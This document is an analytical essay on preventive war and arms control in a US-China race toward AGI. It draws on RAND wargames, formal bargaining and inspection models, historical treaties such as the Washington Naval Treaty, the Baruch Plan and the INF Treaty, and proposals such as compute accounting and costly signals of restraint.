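States can also start defending themselves earlier than the model allows. China does not need AGI to build submarines or decoys. If the laggard could start its defence when the leader started its attack, the lag would drop out of the formula, and the leader's chance of success in the example would be about 12% however far ahead it was. A lead in AI would then matter only for threats that the laggard needed equally advanced AI to counter, which might include cyberattacks.

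In cyber security, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may depend on how much both invest. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws can keep the attacker out. AI that makes flaws easier to find could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, which would make the early period more dangerous.

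In the polarity model, as in Burdette and Demelash, the side in the lead is more likely to attack. When each system is unsure whether it is ahead, attacking becomes less attractive to both, because a system that spends its time preparing an attack may turn out to be behind and have no defence. In Debs and Monteiro's bargaining model, by contrast, hidden investments can cause a war. One difference is that in the polarity model, the system that is behind can spend its time on a defence that works. A state that saw no way to defend itself would have less reason to be cautious.

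### The Two Moonshots exercises

The models assume the players know their payoffs, but in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, much of the argument among participants is about what the payoffs are. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations in which participants face a crisis and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants acted as senior officials advising the American president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. First they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

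The two turns resemble the two windows. In the first, the United States might have had up to 12 months to stop a Chinese monopoly. In the second, it might have had its own monopoly, but only until China caught up. Both depended on technical claims that the participants had to judge but could not check, namely that 12 months was realistic and that the company's system was AGI.

Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

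Some participants worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and they tended to favour countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. In the terms of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the first group thought the prize outweighed the shared cost, and the second thought the reverse. The model assumes that both countries see the costs and benefits the same way, but these participants disagreed about them even though they were advising the same president.

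Some proposals were not aimed at China. Participants often suggested investing more capital in AI, relaxing energy regulations, or giving companies access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Such assessments might do the most to prevent a mistaken attack, because the participants who believed the advantage would last wanted to act fastest.

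This supports the central claim of Burdette and Demelash's study, that the danger comes from leaders who expect AGI to bring a rapid and lasting shift in power. The support is limited because participants already had their own beliefs. Someone who was already hawkish about China might expect a large first-mover advantage and also favour an aggressive response, without the expectation causing the preference.

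There were also only six runs. Even if all six groups had recommended the same response, the share of similar groups that would recommend it could be as low as about 61% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Because participants advised only the American president, the exercises provide little evidence about how Chinese leaders would react to an American lead.

### Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare

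*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, whose plot includes a window for preventive action. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs software flaws. The United States' long-standing secret access to Chinese networks starts to disappear. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but does not prove its involvement.

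RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it vanished, and others suggested stealing the model. Several reasoned in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power, which they thought could justify risking retaliation.

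Many of the participants were ready to escalate even though they did not know how capable the system was, how advanced comparable American models were, or whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI outside its control or someone else. In the polarity model, uncertainty about who is ahead encourages defence. In this exercise it did not restrain many of the participants, perhaps because they would also have lost their means of attack by waiting.

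The sessions are harder to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, but they do not contradict it. Participants mostly discussed sabotage and theft, which they may have expected to stop short of war. The scenario also gave them a strong reason to act immediately. American officials in 1964 had months of studies before they let China test its bomb. By comparison, the 26 games on economic and social disruption covered in another report, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, typically lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. People may also be more willing to take risks when they know a crisis is invented.

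In a third scenario, Societal Warfare, China stirs up anger in the United States over lost jobs and unsafe AI, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven runs of this game, held between June 2025 and April 2026, says that players struggled to decide who was responsible quickly enough to respond. If an attacker could hide behind domestic protest, sabotage would carry less risk of retaliation and Root's equilibrium would be more plausible. However, RAND wrote the Chinese campaign into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would attempt one.

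### Breakwater

RAND's earlier game Tsunami, which RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes, explored how national leaders might handle the development and spread of AGI in general. Breakwater deals specifically with preventive action. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out three questions for it:

- Under what conditions might competitors use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival's progress?
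- How do beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect their behaviour and the risks they will take?
- What makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds?

The first question resembles the one behind CNAS's proposed exercise on intervening against China. But Breakwater covers attacks by either competitor, including attacks to secure a lead and attacks to stop the other side from reaching AGI first. It can therefore address both the leader's window and the rival's.

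RAND presents what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They are best read as ideas to test in further games, not as estimates of how likely an attack is.

The second question bears most directly on the length of the window. In RAND's *AGI Rideout*, an interview from September 2026, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that seeing the race as winner-takes-all makes it less stable, because governments then act on fears about a future that nobody can observe. Frelinger calls time an asset, since a government that expects to be able to handle the next problem does not have to stake everything on one decision.

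Two Moonshots is consistent with this view, but it cannot separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the kind of person who holds it. A game could separate them by randomly giving similar groups different briefings. For instance, some groups could be told that AGI would bring a permanent lead within a year, and others that rivals would catch up. If the groups told to expect a permanent lead attacked more often, the briefing would probably be the cause.

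## Arms control when power is shifting: theory and past negotiations

States that fear a rival's growing lead can agree on limits instead of racing or attacking. Whether they do depends partly on how much longer each side can use force and on which side gains by waiting.

### What each side wants, and when

The rival's bargaining power is greatest early in its window for preventive action, while it can still offer not to attack in exchange for concessions. The concessions it can demand shrink as it grows weaker, as in the earlier example of a gradual fall. A rival that foresees this should try to sign an agreement early. It should also prefer limits on the leader's programme over payments, because the leader could stop paying once the threat of attack had gone.

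The leader gets better terms by waiting. It may still make concessions to keep the peace in the meantime, such as sharing some of its technology or pausing part of its programme, but it will want them to be temporary. It can also drag out the talks. A rival that suspects stalling may set a deadline, as Japan did in 1941.

A short window makes agreement harder for both sides. The leader has less reason to agree because it only has to stall for a few months, and the rival may want more compensation than the leader can provide in that time, as in the earlier example of a sudden fall.

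These preferences change if the trend in power is likely to reverse. A leader that expects to lose its lead, or cannot afford to keep it, gains from an agreement that preserves the current balance of power. A state that is behind but catching up does better by delaying. If both sides expect their position to improve, neither has much reason to sign.

Bas and Coe studied the timing of deals over nuclear programmes in a 2018 paper, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*. They find that a deal is possible only if the two states would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. It is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme.

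If a state leading in AI reasoned this way, it would reject limits until its rival was almost ready to attack. By then, there might be too little time to set up inspections.

States also use arms control to compete. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments usually pursue several at once. His example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences. When power is shifting, each side has an interest in limiting the capabilities in which the other is strongest.

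### Eighteen months to build inspections

Limits on the leader's programme help the rival only if it can detect cheating in time to respond. Suppose the two states need 18 months after signing to agree on procedures, train inspectors and install equipment. The table shows what happens if the leader secretly continues its work from the day it signs.

| Window when talks begin | Length of talks | Pace of secret work | Lead becomes decisive | Time left once inspections work |
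|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | None | Full speed | 9 months after signing | None |
| 9 months | None | Half speed | 18 months after signing | None |
| 9 months | None | One-third speed | 27 months after signing | 9 months |
| 30 months | None | Full speed | 30 months after signing | 12 months |
| 30 months | 8 months | Full speed | 22 months after signing | 4 months |

With a 30-month window and no delay in signing, inspectors could expose the cheating a year before the leader benefited from it. But with a 9-month window, the leader could finish nine months before the inspections worked. A rival that understood this would see little value in the treaty, however strict the inspections were meant to become.

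Long talks can use up the advantage of a long window. In the last row, the rival has four months left, exactly the time it needed to prepare an attack in the timeline at the start, so it would have to discover the cheating at once.

The leader could lengthen its rival's short window by slowing down in a way the rival can already see, such as shutting down large facilities that satellites can watch. If this cut the leader's pace to a third, nine months of progress would take 27 months. An honest pause would be better, because the rival's window stays open as long as the lead isn't growing. But it would be hard to prove in the first 18 months that the pause was honest.

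### Coe and Vaynman on inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government attack. An agreement therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

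Some agreements avoid the problem because satellites, spies and newspapers provide enough information. Talks on freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Without such sources, a state has to admit inspectors.

A numerical version of the model shows how the speed of a programme affects both requirements. It assumes that everything at stake is worth 100 and that the discount factor is 0.99. War now would be worth 50 to the leader and 30 to the rival, and would destroy the remaining 20. If the leader secretly completed its programme, war would be worth 90 to the leader.

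Let h be the chance that one period of secret work completes the programme, and t the chance that the rival detects work that does not. If the work itself costs almost nothing, the leader can be deterred from cheating when

20 × (h + t(1 − h)) ≥ 40h

The two states save 20 by avoiding war, so 20 is the most the rival can offer the leader for complying. The leader loses this reward if it cheats and either succeeds or is caught. Success would raise the value of fighting by 40.

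If the rival cannot reach the necessary t on its own, the leader has to open its sites. It could later expel the inspectors and resume work, which would be worth about 90h + 50(1 − h) to it. For an agreement to hold, what inspectors learn must not make an attack worth more to the rival than

100 − (90h + 50(1 − h))

| Chance of completing the programme each period | Detection needed each period | Highest tolerable value of an attack to the rival |
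|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48 |
| 10% | 11% | 46 |
| 20% | 25% | 42 |
| 30% | 43% | 38 |

An attack is worth 30 to the rival before any inspections. If the programme would take 20 periods on average (the first row), inspections can raise that value by 18 points. If it would take a little over three (the last row), they can raise it by only 8 points, although the rival needs to detect far more. A faster-growing lead therefore requires more intrusive inspections but makes them less acceptable.

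Coe and Vaynman also conclude, more hopefully, that if inspectors could learn nothing militarily useful, states could always make a deal, even about a decisive weapon that one of them could build quickly. With perfect detection, cheating would leave both sides no worse off than if they had never signed. But the model assumes that inspections start working as soon as a state agrees to them, and in the 9-month example the leader finishes before that happens.

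Iraq in the 1990s shows how this problem can end in a preventive war. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that hid weapons work. The same service also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections at these sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

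### Inspections between unequal states

A large lead makes inspections more dangerous for the weaker state, because the stronger one can do more with what it learns. A list of launch sites is most useful to a state that has the forces to destroy them all. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that the Soviet Union feared inspections mainly because they might reveal targets. The weaker state may therefore be less able to accept inspections, even though it has more reason to want an agreement.

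The leader has different secrets to protect. Inspectors might learn how its technology works, which would help the rival catch up. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would reveal more about American ones. This trade-off looks severe for AI because, according to Kreps and colleagues, monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets.

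States can ease the problem by choosing limits that are less sensitive to cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same logic, a limit that stops a leader well short of a decisive advantage is easier to enforce than a limit that stops it just short of one.

Governments' statements about inspections are weak evidence of what they would accept. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse. Officials can also cite the risk of spying when they oppose an agreement for other reasons.

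### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States was building a battle fleet that could overtake Britain's and leave Japan's far behind. Japan was building too, but by 1921 its navy took nearly a third of the national budget. Japan faced a slow decline relative to the United States because battleships took years to complete.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years and scrap those under construction. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he suggested fixing the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6.

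The main dispute was over Japan's share. Its navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage, a standard it still held to in 1941. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their fortifications on some Pacific territories. The treaty of February 1922 gave France and Italy smaller shares.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan's later forecasts support his judgement. In 1941, with no treaty in force, its planners expected their fleet to fall to 30% of the American one by 1944, half the 60% Katō had accepted. The comparison is rough because the treaty ratio did not cover every type of ship.

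The agreement needed no inspectors. Capital ships were enormous, and shipyards usually built them in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship, and a state that detected one early would have years to respond. This helps explain why the delegates could finish in three months.

The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to support their theory, since the same states limited only the weapons they could monitor from outside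 during the same period.

Japan's decision is what one would expect of a state about to fall behind. The American decision is harder to explain, because the United States faced no serious threat of attack and gave up ships that would have put it ahead. One explanation is that it might never have finished those ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes strong opposition in Congress to the naval build-up, led by Senator William Borah. If Congress was going to stop paying for the fleet, Hughes gave up a lead that the United States was unlikely to achieve and got real limits on Japan in return.

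American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages during the conference and learned that it would settle for 60%. Without that information, Hughes might have conceded more. While the treaty limited capital ships, the navies competed in cruisers and other smaller ships. Japan later gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

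In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system of control was working.

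Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

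Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain why the order of steps mattered so much. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could have abandoned the plan after the survey without giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to reveal both at once. But under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

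Smaller stages might have reduced the risk, since each side would have had less to lose if the other stopped. But the most valuable concessions were information, which a state cannot take back. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could build new bombs, but the Soviet Union could not easily hide its mines and laboratories again. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, because some American officers were arguing for preventive war at the time.

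Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics including Wallace considered irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council would stop them.

The plan could also have shortened the warning of an attack. Baruch estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once knowledge had spread and the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. An earlier American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, was meant to make such a seizure less rewarding by spreading plants among countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system broke down. The United States would therefore have given up its lead even if the agreement later failed.

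Neither side was in a hurry to make a deal. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most policymakers expected the American monopoly to last much longer, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, so they saw little need to give it up in a deal. Stalin expected to have his own bomb soon and saw little need to make concessions to end the monopoly. If American leaders had known how soon the first Soviet test would come, a deal might have looked more attractive to them, but so might a preventive war.

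In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many obstacles to agreement that removing one would not have been enough. They agree with Coe and Vaynman that any inspections thorough enough for the United States would have seemed an existential threat to the Soviet Union. But the two countries were also quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and both soon came to treat the talks largely as propaganda. Baruch's vanity also made agreement harder, since he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

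Soviet documents leave some doubt about how firmly Stalin opposed inspections. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway warns that this approval does not mean Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If Gromyko was right, the Baruch Plan would have failed regardless of the order of its stages.

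### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to the INF Treaty, 1983–87

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) explored weapons on the ground and in space that could destroy missiles in flight. Even an imperfect shield might have weakened the Soviet Union's secure second-strike capability, because a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

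This shift would have been large, but it was uncertain and far off. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten more years of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. Any window the Soviet Union had to act before the shift would therefore have been long.

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces within five years, removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and even abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

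Gorbachev and Reagan behaved much as the theory of windows would predict. Gorbachev wanted to limit a technology before it worked, and Reagan would not trade it away while it still held promise. Reagan's offer to share the finished defences raised another commitment problem. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). That December, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but did not restrict SDI. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

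Some of Reagan's supporters believe SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions because it could not afford to compete. Others point out that Soviet scientists advised that decoys and additional missiles would defeat the shield for much less than it cost to build. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West to support his domestic reforms. Fear of SDI may have helped bring him to Reykjavik, but it does not easily explain why he later signed a treaty that did not restrict the programme. He seems to have decided that the Soviet Union could tolerate it.

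Inspections had been a separate obstacle. Intermediate-range missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because they would have exposed stealth technology and other secrets.

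In the second round, the United States proposed continuous monitoring at only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's military strength. Coe and Vaynman argue that these changes made the treaty possible. The changes explain the inspections well, but the treaty also required Gorbachev's decision to set SDI aside.

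The two countries took seven years to get from the first talks to a signed treaty, including a break of more than a year. That is far longer than either window in the 18-month example. They had that much time because both still had a secure second strike, and the Soviet Union could postpone the dispute over SDI without risking its survival. A state that expected to lose its deterrent within months could not have done the same.

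## Proposed AI agreements, assurances and protections

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI race less likely to end in an attack. An agreement that slowed the leader would lengthen the rival's window, giving the rival more time to decide whether to attack. Protecting the leader's programme would close the window, ideally before the rival was ready to attack. Assurances about the leader's future behaviour could remove the rival's reason to attack, even while the window was still open.

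### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

In a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would need to examine a system closely to tell whether it was military or civilian. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would reveal much that had nothing to do with the agreement. Nuclear technology is used much less widely, and an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces. Because of this difference, Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an AI version of the IAEA.

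One proposal is for states to keep AI-enabled weapons easy to distinguish from civilian products. The United States and the Soviet Union once did this with rockets, for unrelated reasons. In the 1960s they deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the launchers were still above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Military AI could run on its own chips and isolated networks, or carry a digital watermark that inspectors could check.

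An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and withhold advanced military AI from countries that did not adopt them. It would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Companies might join to avoid losing business. Similarly, American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

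The cartel would do little to change the rival's window for preventive attack. The rival fears the leader's most advanced AI, which in the United States comes from commercial companies, and labelling weapons would not slow those companies. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that a cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage and no member could keep a secret lead for long. If both conditions held, a rival would have little reason for a preventive attack. In a slower contest, the cartel could still be useful, because a visible arms build-up is less likely to cause a panic than a hidden one.

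### Counting computing power

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, is more hopeful about checking the most advanced AI projects. Only a few companies can make the necessary chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and what most of them have been doing, they can work out the most computing power a secret project could have used. Brundage calls this unaccounted-for computing power "dark compute".

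This could lengthen the window. Suppose the leader, using all of its chips, would need six months to finish a project that would make its advantage decisive. With fewer chips, the project would take proportionally longer.

| Share of the leader's computing power unaccounted for | Time needed for a secret project |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 months |
| 20% | 30 months |
| 10% | 5 years |

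Inspectors who could account for 90% of the leader's chips would extend the window for preventive action from six months to five years. If better algorithms then let the leader do the same work with a quarter of the computing power, the window would shrink to 15 months.

The acceptable amount of dark compute depends on the size of the lead. With the present sixteenfold American lead in computing power, 6% of the American total is about as much as all the Chinese labs have. If the Chinese labs hid 6% of theirs, the hidden share would equal less than 0.4% of the American total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the leader's chips much more strictly than for the rival's, and the leader might well object.

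A country can also run a data centre on someone else's territory, and tracking chips will get harder if China makes more of its own. Outside observers cannot tell whether a chip is doing military or civilian work. Brundage hopes that special hardware could confirm certain facts about an AI system without revealing the rest, but Vaynman and Volpe expect effective checks to expose algorithms and training data.

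Their disagreement matters less if the agreement limits the size of all AI projects, whatever their purpose, because inspectors would not need to distinguish military work from civilian work. But this limit would also hold back commercial AI, so the leader would give up more by accepting it.

Brundage suggests enforcing the rules by making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, possibly with a remote off-switch. Trade sanctions could follow, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten force. This comes close to the preventive attack that the agreement is meant to avoid, although Brundage says the threat would apply only when a state had broken a well-defined standard. That standard would give governments the threshold that MAIM lacks, but it would not make a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state any more credible.

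### How long verification would take to build

Estimates of development time are rough. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 technical report which found that chips that could enforce limits on their own use might take "several years" to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start early because some methods involve steps that must be done in sequence, so extra money would not speed them up much. It also points out that several imperfect methods could work well in combination, so a first version would not have to wait for the best hardware.

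If the special chips took three years to develop and two more to replace most of the existing ones, the full system would be five years away, compared with 18 months in the earlier treaty example. Counting chips and watching data centres by satellite could begin much sooner, so a rival with a short window would have to rely on these cruder checks.

Whether five years is too long depends on when AGI arrives. In 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If so, the hardware would come too late to check the first such systems. Vaynman and Volpe assumed that AGI would arrive in the early to mid-2030s, in which case governments that started now might just finish in time.

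Before entering an agreement, governments also need chip registries, licences and audits at home, because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. In the game model described in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, each of two states first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. It then chooses repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible at all.

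In the model, verification also deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to punish it. Suppose a state gains 6 units by cheating, its rival takes two months to detect it, and punishment then takes away 1 unit per month until AGI arrives. The state gains overall if AGI is less than eight months away, however reliable the detection is. RAND recommends agreeing in advance on consequences that would continue after AGI. These might work against a state with a modest lead, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them.

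### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this agreement as modest but a possible foundation for talks on mutual restraint. The agreement puts no limit on AI development, so it does not change how long either state could use force. It would be useful in a crisis, when a state that was losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide whether to retaliate.

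RAND expects cooperation to be easiest on dangers that neither country can manage alone, such as terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, Brundage thinks both governments could accept minimum standards for human oversight of AI, for protecting the most capable models from theft, and for keeping AI from helping people make biological and other weapons. Because neither country has to give up its place in the AI race to agree to these standards, they are easier to negotiate but would not reassure a rival that feared the leading country itself.

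Even so, such talks could save time later. Officials who had already agreed on how to report an AI accident would have contacts and procedures to use if they had to negotiate something more urgent.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could go ahead with powerful AI while avoiding a preventive war. It could try to convince other countries that it would never use this AI to threaten their survival. They present this as being in America's own interest, because giving up the option of destroying its rivals would lower its risk of being attacked.

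Pointing out that private companies are developing the AI would not be enough to reassure a rival state. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest give two reasons rivals might not believe the promise. The first is the power-shift problem, an extreme form of the commitment problem. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The second is the type-shift problem. American intentions could change, either because a new president wants different things or because the prospect of dominance changes what the current one wants.

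States often make promises believable through costly signals, which are actions with drawbacks that would deter a government that did not mean what it said. Patell and Guest assess four kinds. One example of a costly signal, a foreign base, comes from research on how states show they will defend an ally.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness as a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
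| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a foreign base | An aggressive state would also pay |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | An aggressive state would also pay |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party | The deposit must be worth more than dominance |

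Sunk and instalment costs fail as assurances because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does. An aggressive leader would accept these costs, wait until its advantage was decisive and then use it. The other two kinds of cost increase the penalty for breaking the promise, so they could work if the penalty were large enough.

Patell and Guest suggest that AI chips could serve as the deposit. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. To avoid this loss, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. If the United States could recover the deposit only some years after reaching a given level of AI, rivals would also have a period of relative safety in which to catch up.

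### Why doubt makes a promise easier to believe

A result in Patell and Guest's appendix shows how much reassurance a rival would need. A preventive war would cost the rival c, and domination by the leader would cost it a larger amount, V. Suppose the leader is restrained now and has a chance p of turning aggressive once it has a decisive advantage. Waiting then costs the rival pV on average, so it holds back only if

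p ≤ c/V

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it thinks the leader is more than 10% likely to turn aggressive. Few governments could make a rival 90% confident that their successors won't turn aggressive.

The formula assumes that the leader is sure to gain a decisive advantage and that a war would be sure to prevent it. If the advantage has only a chance a of materialising, and an attack only a chance e of preventing it, the condition becomes

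p ≤ c/(aeV)

The table shows the highest chance of aggression that the rival would tolerate if domination is ten times as bad as war. It assumes that a failed attack does not make the leader more aggressive.

| Chance that the lead becomes decisive | Attack certain to work | Attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | Any |

This supports Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is hard to demonstrate to a rival that is certain of the danger, but much easier if the rival has doubts. In the bottom row, the leader only has to seem more likely than not to behave well.

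The rival's doubt may not last, however. If the leader's AI kept improving and the rival raised its estimate from 20% to 100%, the rival's tolerance would fall from 50% to 10%, and promises that had been sufficient would no longer be enough. The leader would need stronger assurances ready before then, since the rival might not wait for it to design them.

### Making domination impossible

The strongest assurances would make the leader unable to dominate other countries, rather than just discourage it from doing so. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lack the capabilities needed for domination, or that would refuse to help dominate another country even if the government ordered them to.

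No one can yet make AI systems reliably refuse to help with domination. A rival would also have to verify that the known systems could not help with it and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems would require the same accounting of chips as an arms control agreement. An AI system that passed every test might still make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions.

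Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to an attack. These would have to detect which side attacked first, and each side would try to fool the other's shields. A simpler kind of weapon would shut down whenever it entered the rival's territory, so it would only have to track its own location. Either kind would reassure a rival only if it made up a large part of the leader's arsenal.

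Other measures could start sooner. AI developers could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more control over decisions to strike first. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, so a sudden attack with AI-enabled weapons might not count.

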